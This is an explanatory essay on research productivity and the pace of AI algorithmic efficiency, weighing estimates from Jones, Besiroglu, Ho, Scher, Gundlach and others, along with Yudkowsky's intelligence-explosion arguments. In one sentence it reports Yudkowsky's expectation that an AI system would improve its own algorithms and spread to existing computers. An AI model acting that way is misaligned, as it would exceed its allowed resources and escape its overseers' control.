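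Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that if the rest of American research came to depend on compute to the same degree, productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 per cent a year, or 1.7 to 2 times its average from 1948 to 2021. Other fields might gain less, because computer vision has unusually plentiful data. More importantly when inputs are fixed, most of this acceleration comes from investment. Scientists become more productive because their employers buy them more computers, and the faster growth then funds still more computers. A society whose stock of computers had stopped growing would not get the permanent increase in productivity growth.

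### The burden of knowledge

Each advance also leaves more for the next researcher to learn, which Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate, so as a field grows, its newcomers must either study longer or learn a smaller part of it. Longer study leaves fewer years for invention, and narrower expertise makes each inventor more dependent on others.

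Jones tested this with US patent records. These contain no dates of birth, so he used a program to look them up by inventors' names and postcodes on a public records website. It found unique matches for about 56,000 inventors. Among people who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6 per cent rise in specialisation per decade. The matched inventors were not a random sample, but the trends in team size and specialisation also appear among them.

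He then compared fields, measuring the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors in deeper fields worked in larger teams and switched fields less. The average team had 2.91 inventors for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices. But the age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, whether the invention was furniture or nuclear equipment. Jones argues that if one field demanded many more years of study than another for the same expected income, people would avoid it. So people study for similar lengths of time in every field, and specialize more narrowly in deep ones.

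In his growth model, the burden acts much like a shortage of easy ideas and adds to β. How much it adds is uncertain, but the measured trends look too small to explain most of the fall in research productivity. An extra 0.66 years of preparation shortens a 36-year career by about 2 per cent, or 0.2 per cent a year. Growing teams lower the number of patents per inventor by about 1.2 per cent a year, if each inventor still works on the same number of patents. Together these come to roughly a quarter of the 5.3 per cent annual decline that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy. The calculation leaves out any loss in the quality of ideas when nobody on a team understands the whole problem, which could be the larger effect.

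Better methods can lighten the burden. A good textbook shortens training, and a search engine makes some of it unnecessary. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) suggests that an AI system's ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may be an essential advantage for this reason.

### Duplication

Parallel researchers waste some of their effort because they pursue the same ideas or cannot pass on what they know. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a 1999 chess match to illustrate how poorly human thought combines. More than 50,000 people took part at least once in an internet game against Garry Kasparov, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and several young chess stars advising them. Together they played far better than any of them could have alone, and Kasparov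 said he had never worked so hard on a game, but he still won. The players could exchange arguments, but none could hand over a half-finished analysis for a hundred others to continue. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example.

Yudkowsky believes science as a whole gains very little from extra scientists, because the world did not obviously change more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though their number had grown vastly. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and the pattern could also arise because problems got harder. He argues more usefully that many discoveries depend on earlier ones, so a project needs a sequence of steps as well as a total number of hours. For example, nobody could have designed a jet aircraft at the same time as the first internal combustion engine.

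The condition for sustained growth multiplies η by λ, which treats a team that has doubled its yield like a team that has doubled in size, with the same duplication. But a team that works twice as fast can finish one experiment and use the result in the next, which a second team working alongside it could not do. Gains in speed may therefore avoid much of the duplication, and the condition would then be closer to comparing η directly with β. For the whole economy, if λ is 0.5 and β is 1.7, the required η would fall from 3.4 to 1.7. It would still be high, since each doubling of technology would have to speed up research more than threefold.

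### Steps that no tool speeds up

A faster tool saves time only on the steps where researchers use it. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for analysis and five for growing cells in a dish. If software makes the analysis ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 days, and the laboratory completes 1.8 times as many projects. If the analysis becomes a hundred times faster, it completes 1.98 times as many. Even if the analysis takes no time at all, the cells still need five days, so output only doubles. In general, if u is the share of the work that stays as slow as before and the rest becomes s times faster,

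increase in output = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

which can never exceed 1/u. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

In the earlier growth example with η at 1.5, the team took 15 years to raise A to 16, by which time its methods yielded 64 times as much per hour. If the better methods apply to only half of the work, the total yield can never more than double, and raising A to 16 takes 82 years. By then growth has slowed to 1.2 per cent and is still falling. Better methods can keep offsetting rising difficulty only if they spread to the slow steps too.

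In his paper on AI, Benjamin Jones extends this reasoning to a laboratory that can move its budget from one task to another. He divides research into many tasks and combines their outputs with a harmonic mean, an average in which the weakest tasks count most. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at everything this third pays for, the laboratory could spend 1.5 times as much on its people. The machine tasks would also stop holding the others back, which would speed research up by another factor of 1.5, making it 2.25 times as fast overall. But much of that third pays for things such as buildings, materials and telescopes. If AI could do only half of the tasks the third covers, research would be just 1.44 times as fast, even if AI were infinitely productive at them.

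The share of human research tasks that machines take over matters much more. On the same assumptions, and with unlimited productivity at whatever machines do, the acceleration is at most 4-fold if they take over a quarter of these tasks and 225-fold if they take over nine-tenths. A tenfold acceleration requires them to take over at least about half. Jones expects the results to differ widely between fields. Thinking makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics or software design, whereas experiments make up much of the work in drug development and particle physics. He adds that these are initial accelerations, which would shrink over time wherever progress gets harder.

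The size of these ceilings depends on the assumption that contributions combine as a harmonic mean, and the evidence for that is indirect. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated how contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found something close to a harmonic mean in the median field. But they studied differences between people in a team, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also notes that his computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime to invert by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

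In computer vision, Besiroglu and colleagues found that compute and skill replace each other more easily than this. Their estimates imply no ceiling on what more compute could achieve, but with the same researchers, a thousand times the compute would make progress only about three times as fast.

The slow share of the work can also shrink over time. When thought is scarce, nobody has much reason to build faster instruments. Yudkowsky observes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers' time is scarcer than their equipment's. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their instruments, so doubling the speed of their thinking would do little to speed up their research. If thought became abundant everywhere, laboratories would invest in faster instruments and robots. Yudkowsky concedes that building these takes much longer than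 rewriting a program, so slow equipment could still hold up fast researchers for some time.

### The argument from unchanging brains

Yudkowsky's best-known argument about research speed starts from Moore's law. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every couple of years while their brains ran at the same speed. If the researchers themselves ran on computers, they would think faster with each new generation of chips. If the first doubling took 18 months, the next would take 9 and the one after that 4.5, and the number of doublings would reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe these figures, but he did believe that faster researchers would speed up Moore's law and that it made little sense to extend the old curve as though it depended on the calendar.

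He supported this with the Lucas critique from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past data may break down when people change the conditions that produced it, as the link between inflation and unemployment did when US policy changed. The economist Robin Hanson distrusted Yudkowsky's alternative because it relied on unobserved quantities, such as the "difficulty" of chip research. Hanson thought that people should show that new abstractions work on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones.

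Chips improved much faster than Intel's workforce grew, so the rising number of researchers does not fully explain the progress. As Yudkowsky's colleague Carl Shulman remarked, Intel does not employ 343 million people. Yudkowsky knew that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours into each generation of chips. Hoffman's post makes a version of the objection that the number of researchers rose even if their brains stayed the same, noting that makers of many products cut their costs exponentially only while their total output also grew exponentially.

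Bloom and colleagues later estimated the missing measure of difficulty, and their estimates show that the reply is weak for chips. Transistor counts rose so much faster than research effort that β is only 0.2. Suppose all the researchers were programs whose speed rose in proportion to the number of transistors, so that η is 1. If λ is also 1, λη exceeds β by 0.8. If growth starts at 35 per cent a year, the first doubling takes about 18 months, the second 10 and the third 6. Allowing for the growth in research effort delays the explosion in the formula by less than a year.

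The same reasoning fails for the economy as a whole. With β at 3.4, growth would still slow down even if researchers became twice as fast whenever productivity doubled. Each doubling would take about 5 times as long as the last, instead of 10.6 times as long without the speedup. Yudkowsky argued that any difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would also imply, wrongly, that human engineers could not have achieved exponential progress. His argument holds only if the number of engineers stayed constant, but the economy's exponential growth relied on a 23-fold rise in research effort.

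Even for chips, the calculation assumes that every part of the work gets faster. Chip research involves building factories and waiting for test wafers, and if half of that work kept its old pace, transistor counts would double at best every year instead of every two years. More transistors also do not guarantee faster thought. Yudkowsky notes that the speed at which processors carry out sequential steps had barely risen since 2004, so programs could use the extra transistors only by running more steps at once.

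By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much. He thought an AI system would gain more from improving its own algorithms and from spreading to computers that already existed than from waiting years for a new chip factory.

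## How fast machine learning algorithms become more efficient

Machine learning algorithms have improved faster than the chips they run on. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, estimates that better hardware has multiplied computing power per dollar by about 1.5 each year for six decades. Recent estimates of the yearly gain in language models' algorithmic efficiency mostly fall between 3-fold and 20-fold, with very wide margins of error. Some researchers get these figures by tracking the least compute anyone has needed to reach a fixed score, and others by fitting an equation to the records of many models.

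### Following a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown reimplemented 15 popular open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest. By 2019, the best model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Some newer models needed fewer passes through the training images, and some did less arithmetic per image. The measured gain depends on how much compute the first model's training wasted. AlexNet's developers ran about 90 passes, and if they had stopped after 62, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

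The choice of score has a larger effect on the measured pace. An old design can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so newer designs appear to save little. It might need vastly more compute to reach a hard score, so the saving looks enormous. Epoch AI, in its summary of an image recognition study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, says the measured pace can vary about tenfold depending on the score chosen.

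### Fitting a scaling law

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided having to choose a score by fitting an equation to about a hundred image-recognition models. Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in their 2024 paper. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's errors from its size and its training data:

L = E + a / N^p + b / D^q

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, as before. E is the error that no model can avoid, and a, b, p and q are constants. To include progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each piece of text counts for more every year. If T is the number of years since some starting date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of the two effects, the equation becomes

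L = E + a / (N × e^(g_N × T))^p + b / (D × e^(g_D × T))^q

A computer then searches for the constants and growth rates that best match the recorded losses. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

This rate is the same for every loss, so there is no need to choose a loss threshold. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the method as averaging over thresholds, and notes that it needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

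Studies report their results either as halving times or as yearly factors. A halving time of h months is equivalent to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so a halving time of 8 months gives a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A factor of 10 a year is 3.3 halvings, or one every 3.6 months. Small differences in halving time become large differences in the yearly factor when progress is fast. Shortening the halving time from 16 months to 14 raises the factor from 1.7 to 1.8, but shortening it from 4 months to 2 raises it from 8 to 64.

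Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on standard collections of text. After trying about 90 versions of their equation, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 22 months. Efficiency therefore multiplied by about 2.8 each year, with an interval from 1.5 to 64. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, or a factor of 3.9 a year. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu had found a halving time of 9 months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95 per cent interval for the yearly factor from 1.4 to 8.

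Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress had sped up, by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but other dividing years made little difference, so they found no strong evidence of a lasting acceleration.

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that better methods had the same effect as 22,000 times as much compute between 2014 and 2023. No model in their data matches another's performance with even 10,000 times less compute, partly because early researchers did not train models so large that later ones could match them with so little compute. The total is an extrapolation from many smaller gains, and Ho and colleagues advise caution about it.

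### Laboratories of unequal skill

The fitted equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that methods differ between laboratories, and that each laboratory decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how good its methods are.

This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most text, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the text. Text then seems more useful than it is, and progress over time seems slower than it is. But a laboratory with excellent methods may beat its rivals with a modest amount of text, while they make up for poor methods by using more. Text then seems less useful than it is, and progress seems too fast.

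Whitfill found a hint of the second bias. Experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the methods fixed give an exponent q of about 0.37, whereas the historical fit gave about 0.04. The growth rate g is estimated by dividing by q, so it could be nine times too high. If the same correction held for parameters as well as text, dividing g (rather than the yearly factor) by nine would reduce the estimate from 2.8 times a year to about 1.12 times, or 12 per cent a year.

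Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the sizes of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations using the dates and amounts of text from Ho and colleagues' data. When the true growth rate was 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent if better laboratories tended to use more text, and 93 per cent if they tended to use less.

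Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, replied in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thought that efficiency was rising several-fold a year, because other kinds of evidence support that rate. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 2025 used about as much training compute as its GPT-3 from 2020 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Differences between companies cannot explain the gap, since OpenAI made both models. Ho estimates an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, based on how scores rise with compute among other GPT models, whereas a gain of 12 per cent a year would not have doubled efficiency in those five years.

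### Comparing models from the same family

Companies often release several sizes of a model, built with the same methods and similar data. Comparing the sizes shows the effect of extra compute alone, which avoids much of Whitfill's problem.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used such families to study recent models. Most tests of AI, or benchmarks, become too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. They therefore combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute:

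capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. In three families of Meta's Llama models, doubling the compute raised capability by an average of 0.12 units. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.30 units a year, as much as two and a half doublings of compute would have added. Each year's improvement in methods therefore raised capability about as much as using six times the compute would have.

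Estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year, mainly because k differs between model families. Llama 2 implies 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20. Extra compute helped less within the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to better methods. Ho, Denain and their co-authors do not know why this family differs, and it strongly affects the average because there are only three families.

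They tried several other calculations:

- Following the models with the best methods, instead of those with the highest capability, gives 9 times a year, with a range from 3 to 40.
- Estimating the effects of compute and release date together gives 20 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 40.
- Following the least compute needed for a fixed range of capability gives a median of about 10 times, but individual results run from 2 to 400.
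- Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7 or 3.5 times, depending on which models count as the frontier.

The last approach probably gives too low a figure. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the approach attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. The same correlation makes it hard to separate the two effects in the calculation that gave 20.

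Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also compared models within families, but measured what they could do by their time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The evaluation organisation METR tracks it. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37 per cent, since the horizon rose as compute to the power 0.454. The growth that compute cannot account for then gives the rate of algorithmic progress:

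growth rate of A = (growth rate of time horizon / 0.454) − growth rate of training compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9 to 37. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, which is a better indicator of usefulness than skill at predicting text. But they had only two model families, and for one of them, Qwen, they inferred the time horizons from other benchmarks.

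### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match the performance of an earlier model. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure, because researchers can compare the earlier model with a later one that matches it using less compute. To measure frontier progress, they have to estimate how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone used with them at the time.

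Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers can train on the leader's output, learn some of its methods, and know from the start that the goal is possible. But if extra compute brings little benefit at the frontier, it could take an enormous amount of compute to match the effect of a better method there.

The highest recent estimate is for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a score that earlier models have already reached. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier one and fitted a line through them. A weighted average of the slopes implies that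 the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly 60 a year, halving every two months. The median slope implies a factor of 16 a year.

In one example of fast catch-up, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and surpassed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall about 40-fold per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets part of the saving in training.

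One critic objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. The critic argued that almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. He also pointed to scores for which neither model had set the starting point. The compute needed to reach those scores still fell 16- to 26-fold a year.

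The critic accepted that the two models did not drive the result, but still thought it was too high, because developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts of how much less compute it would take to match a leading Chinese model a year later. Scher forecast 20 times less, and the critic about 13 times less.

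The median is a better guide than the average, which depends on weights that Scher chose and on a few extreme slopes. The compute needed fell by a factor of 30,000 a year at one score and by a factor of 2 at another. Scher's overall judgement was that it fell by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

### Efficiency in running models

Companies rarely disclose how much compute their models need to run, but they publish prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

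Competition and cheaper hardware account for some of this decline. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers cannot charge much more than the computing costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attributed to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a figure of 3.2 for a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

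Other researchers had found that the price per token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. But newer models often write long chains of reasoning, so an answer can still be expensive even when each token is cheap. Gundlach and colleagues also studied a later period and many more models, which may explain part of the difference.

How quickly costs fall depends on the score, as it did for image recognition. Before any adjustment for competition or hardware, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science benchmark fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the improvement on the science benchmark coincided with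 higher spending per run. AI researchers of a fixed quality are therefore becoming cheaper, even though the best available ones have been getting more expensive.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table gives each result as a yearly factor.

| Source | What it measures | Central estimate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet | 1.7 | none given |
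| Erdil and Besiroglu, via Epoch AI | Training compute for image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute for predicting text | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability score | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a given time horizon | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 |
| Scher, for MIRI | Training compute to catch up | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 around his judgement of 20 |
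| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference compute for a given score | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |

All the estimates for recent training rely on little data. A model can be used only if its release date, training compute and performance are known, and leading companies often keep the compute secret. Outsiders then have to estimate it, and a single mistake can make a model wrongly appear to be the most efficient yet. Even correct figures can mislead when there are few of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would increase by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

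Another difficulty is that training now has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers improve it with selected examples and problems whose answers they can grade. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training. Later studies test models after both stages, but their compute figures mostly cover only the first. If a company moves 4 of its 10 units of pre-training compute to post-training, the recorded compute falls by 40 per cent even though the total is the same. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models he studied, but much more for some, such as Grok 4.

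Estimates that leave out post-training understate the rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates in its newsletter that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Studies whose data end in 2023 do not include this gain.

If companies tune their models to benchmarks, progress will look faster than it is. To check for this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares benchmarks on which AI companies publish their results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the published ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so even if the difference is real, it equals less than three months of progress. The comparison doesn't test whether either kind of benchmark reflects useful work.

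In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was that algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, counting all training compute, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He warned that this number might change from one day to the next. In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four estimates and arrived at 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He relied mainly on the estimate for inference because he wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The two figures are compatible, since training and inference can improve at different speeds and Ho's interval includes nearly all of Tadepalli's range.

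Policy writers choose different figures from these estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* cites 6 but uses 3 to calculate the growth of effective compute. It multiplies 3 by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for higher spending to get 11.25, then rounds this down to a conservative estimate of about 10-fold growth a year. Using Ho's figure of 10 instead of 3 would give 37.5.

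*The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year for improvement in algorithmic efficiency. It warns that rules based on training compute may stop working once a dangerous model needs little of it. The compute needed would fall a thousandfold in just over six years at 3 times a year, three years at 10 times, and 20 months at 60 times. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind here because the concern is that others will use little compute to repeat what a leading company has done.

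For a leading laboratory whose compute has stopped growing, frontier progress matters more. Comparisons within model families come closest to measuring it, because they estimate what older methods would have done with more compute. Their central estimates are efficiency gains of 3.5 and 6 times a year. At the higher rate, better methods alone would raise the capability of the best models by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the recent pace. This assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements as quickly as before. It also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes.

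## Which gains remain if training runs stop growing

Scale-dependent improvements are methods that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. If training runs stopped growing, laboratories would lose the part of measured progress that comes from these improvements. How much progress would remain depends on how large that part has been and how much of the rest came from better training data.

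### Two scaling lines

A scaling line shows how a model's error falls as its training compute rises. The line is roughly straight when researchers subtract the error that no model can avoid and plot the remaining error against compute on logarithmic scales. A new method whose line runs parallel to an old method's saves the same factor of compute at every training run size, while one with a steeper line saves a larger factor in larger runs.

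Let C be the compute of a run. Suppose the old method's avoidable error is a / C^p and the new method's is b / C^q, where a, b, p and q are constants. To match a run of size C with the new method, the old one needs a different amount of compute, C_old. Solving a / C_old^p = b / C^q gives

saving = C_old / C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If q equals p, the last factor is 1, so the saving is constant. If p is 0.06 and q is 0.09, the saving grows with the square root of C. The table shows the second case for two lines that cross at 10¹⁴ operations.

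| Run with the new method | Compute the old method needs for the same error | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | none |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 100-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 10²³ | 1,000-fold |
| 10²² | 10²⁶ | 10,000-fold |

Suppose a laboratory adopts the new method and then invents nothing more, while its runs grow 4.2-fold a year, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives for leading models. The saving grows with the square root of compute, so it roughly doubles every year. Anyone comparing each year's model with the old method would conclude that algorithmic efficiency was doubling annually, though a comparison with the new method would show no progress. If the laboratory's runs stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the saving would remain a hundredfold.

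### From LSTMs to Transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and co-authors, November 2025, revised a year later) looked for this effect in real language models. The researchers started with a small, modern version of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

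| Newer component | Compute saving over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals inside the network before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters during training, instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding, a way of representing word order | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a formula that the network applies to its internal signals | 1.17-fold |
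| A newer schedule for how fast training adjusts the parameters | under 1.05-fold |

These gains do not multiply. Judging by the separate tests, reverting four components should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four together reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. An old component may do badly in a modern model because the model's designers chose everything else to suit its replacement. Gundlach's team compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. Testing components one at a time therefore overstates what each one contributed.

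The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM processes text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward, while a Transformer can process all the pieces of a passage at once during training. They trained both in eight sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and the Transformer's scaling line was steeper, so its advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM in runs of around 10¹⁵ operations, and 29 times less at around 3 × 10¹⁶. The Transformer with four older components had almost the same slope as the modern one, so updating those components saves roughly the same factor of compute at every size.

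The benefit of changing the balance between model size and training text also depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others advised laboratories to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and others found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach's team calculated the compute saved by the newer rule from the published equations, without training models. The two rules perform about equally well at 10²⁰ operations, and the gap between them grows in larger runs.

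Finally, the team extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of leading runs in 2023.

| Source of the gain since LSTMs | Saving | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

Nearly 90% of the doublings came from the two scale-dependent changes. Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach's team cite other studies that found a saving of about threefold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into pieces. Together, these would explain most of the remaining factor.

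The same inventions helped far less in small training runs. At a fixed 10¹⁶ operations, the estimated gain from a decade of algorithmic progress was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over the same period. The usual claim that algorithms improve much faster than hardware is therefore true only for laboratories with very large runs.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

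The largest LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the measured lines by more than five powers of ten. The paper's original version extended them further, to 10²³ operations, and estimated a total of 21,400-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and points out that the saving might grow at a different rate at larger sizes.

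The revision shows how sensitive the 2023 total is to small changes in the measured savings. The original version gave savings of 6.3-fold and 26-fold in the small runs and a total of 6,930-fold for 2023. The revision raised both small-run savings but halved the total, because the saving now grows 3.7-fold between the two measured sizes instead of 4.1-fold. That slight change in slope makes a large difference when extrapolated over so many powers of ten.

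The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have, since few researchers have tried to scale them up. In one test, Gundlach's team turned off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training, and the LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Other untried settings might narrow the gap further or change the slope.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from larger runs, using the translation results that Google researchers published when they introduced the Transformer in 2017. A Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations did as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold saving. A larger Transformer used about 50 times less compute than its rival. The first version of Gundlach's extrapolation implied a 91-fold saving for that year. These results suggest that the Transformer's advantage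 kept growing well beyond the sizes that Gundlach's team tested, though perhaps more slowly than the team first thought. However, the older systems included a different kind of network, and translation is only one task.

The 2.6-fold saving from everything else includes a saving of about twofold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks on each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies that found larger savings from mixture-of-experts, 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in another. In both, the saving grew with the size of the training run. If these studies are right, scale-dependent methods account for even more of the progress.

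### Methods that also help small runs

Sanderson and colleagues trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters to separate compute-dependent methods, which help mainly in large runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at every size. They added one method at a time to a basic model and recorded how much sooner the modified model reached the basic model's final error. A figure below 1 in the table means the model needed more compute with the method than without it.

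| Method | Their classification | Saving, smaller model | Saving, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods reduce the work done by attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each piece of text to the others. As expected, they hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. However, the combined saving from the methods that were supposedly independent of size also fell, by almost half, when the model doubled in size, so it could be smaller still in a leading model. Two sizes are too few to show where either trend ends. The larger model's results are also odd, because both attention methods reached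 a lower error than the basic model, which should have given them savings above 1.

FlashAttention speeds up training by moving data around the chip more efficiently, while leaving the number of operations almost unchanged. It cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for a smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for a larger one. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would benefit, because the same chips would complete more operations each day. These gains end once a chip reaches its maximum number of operations per second.

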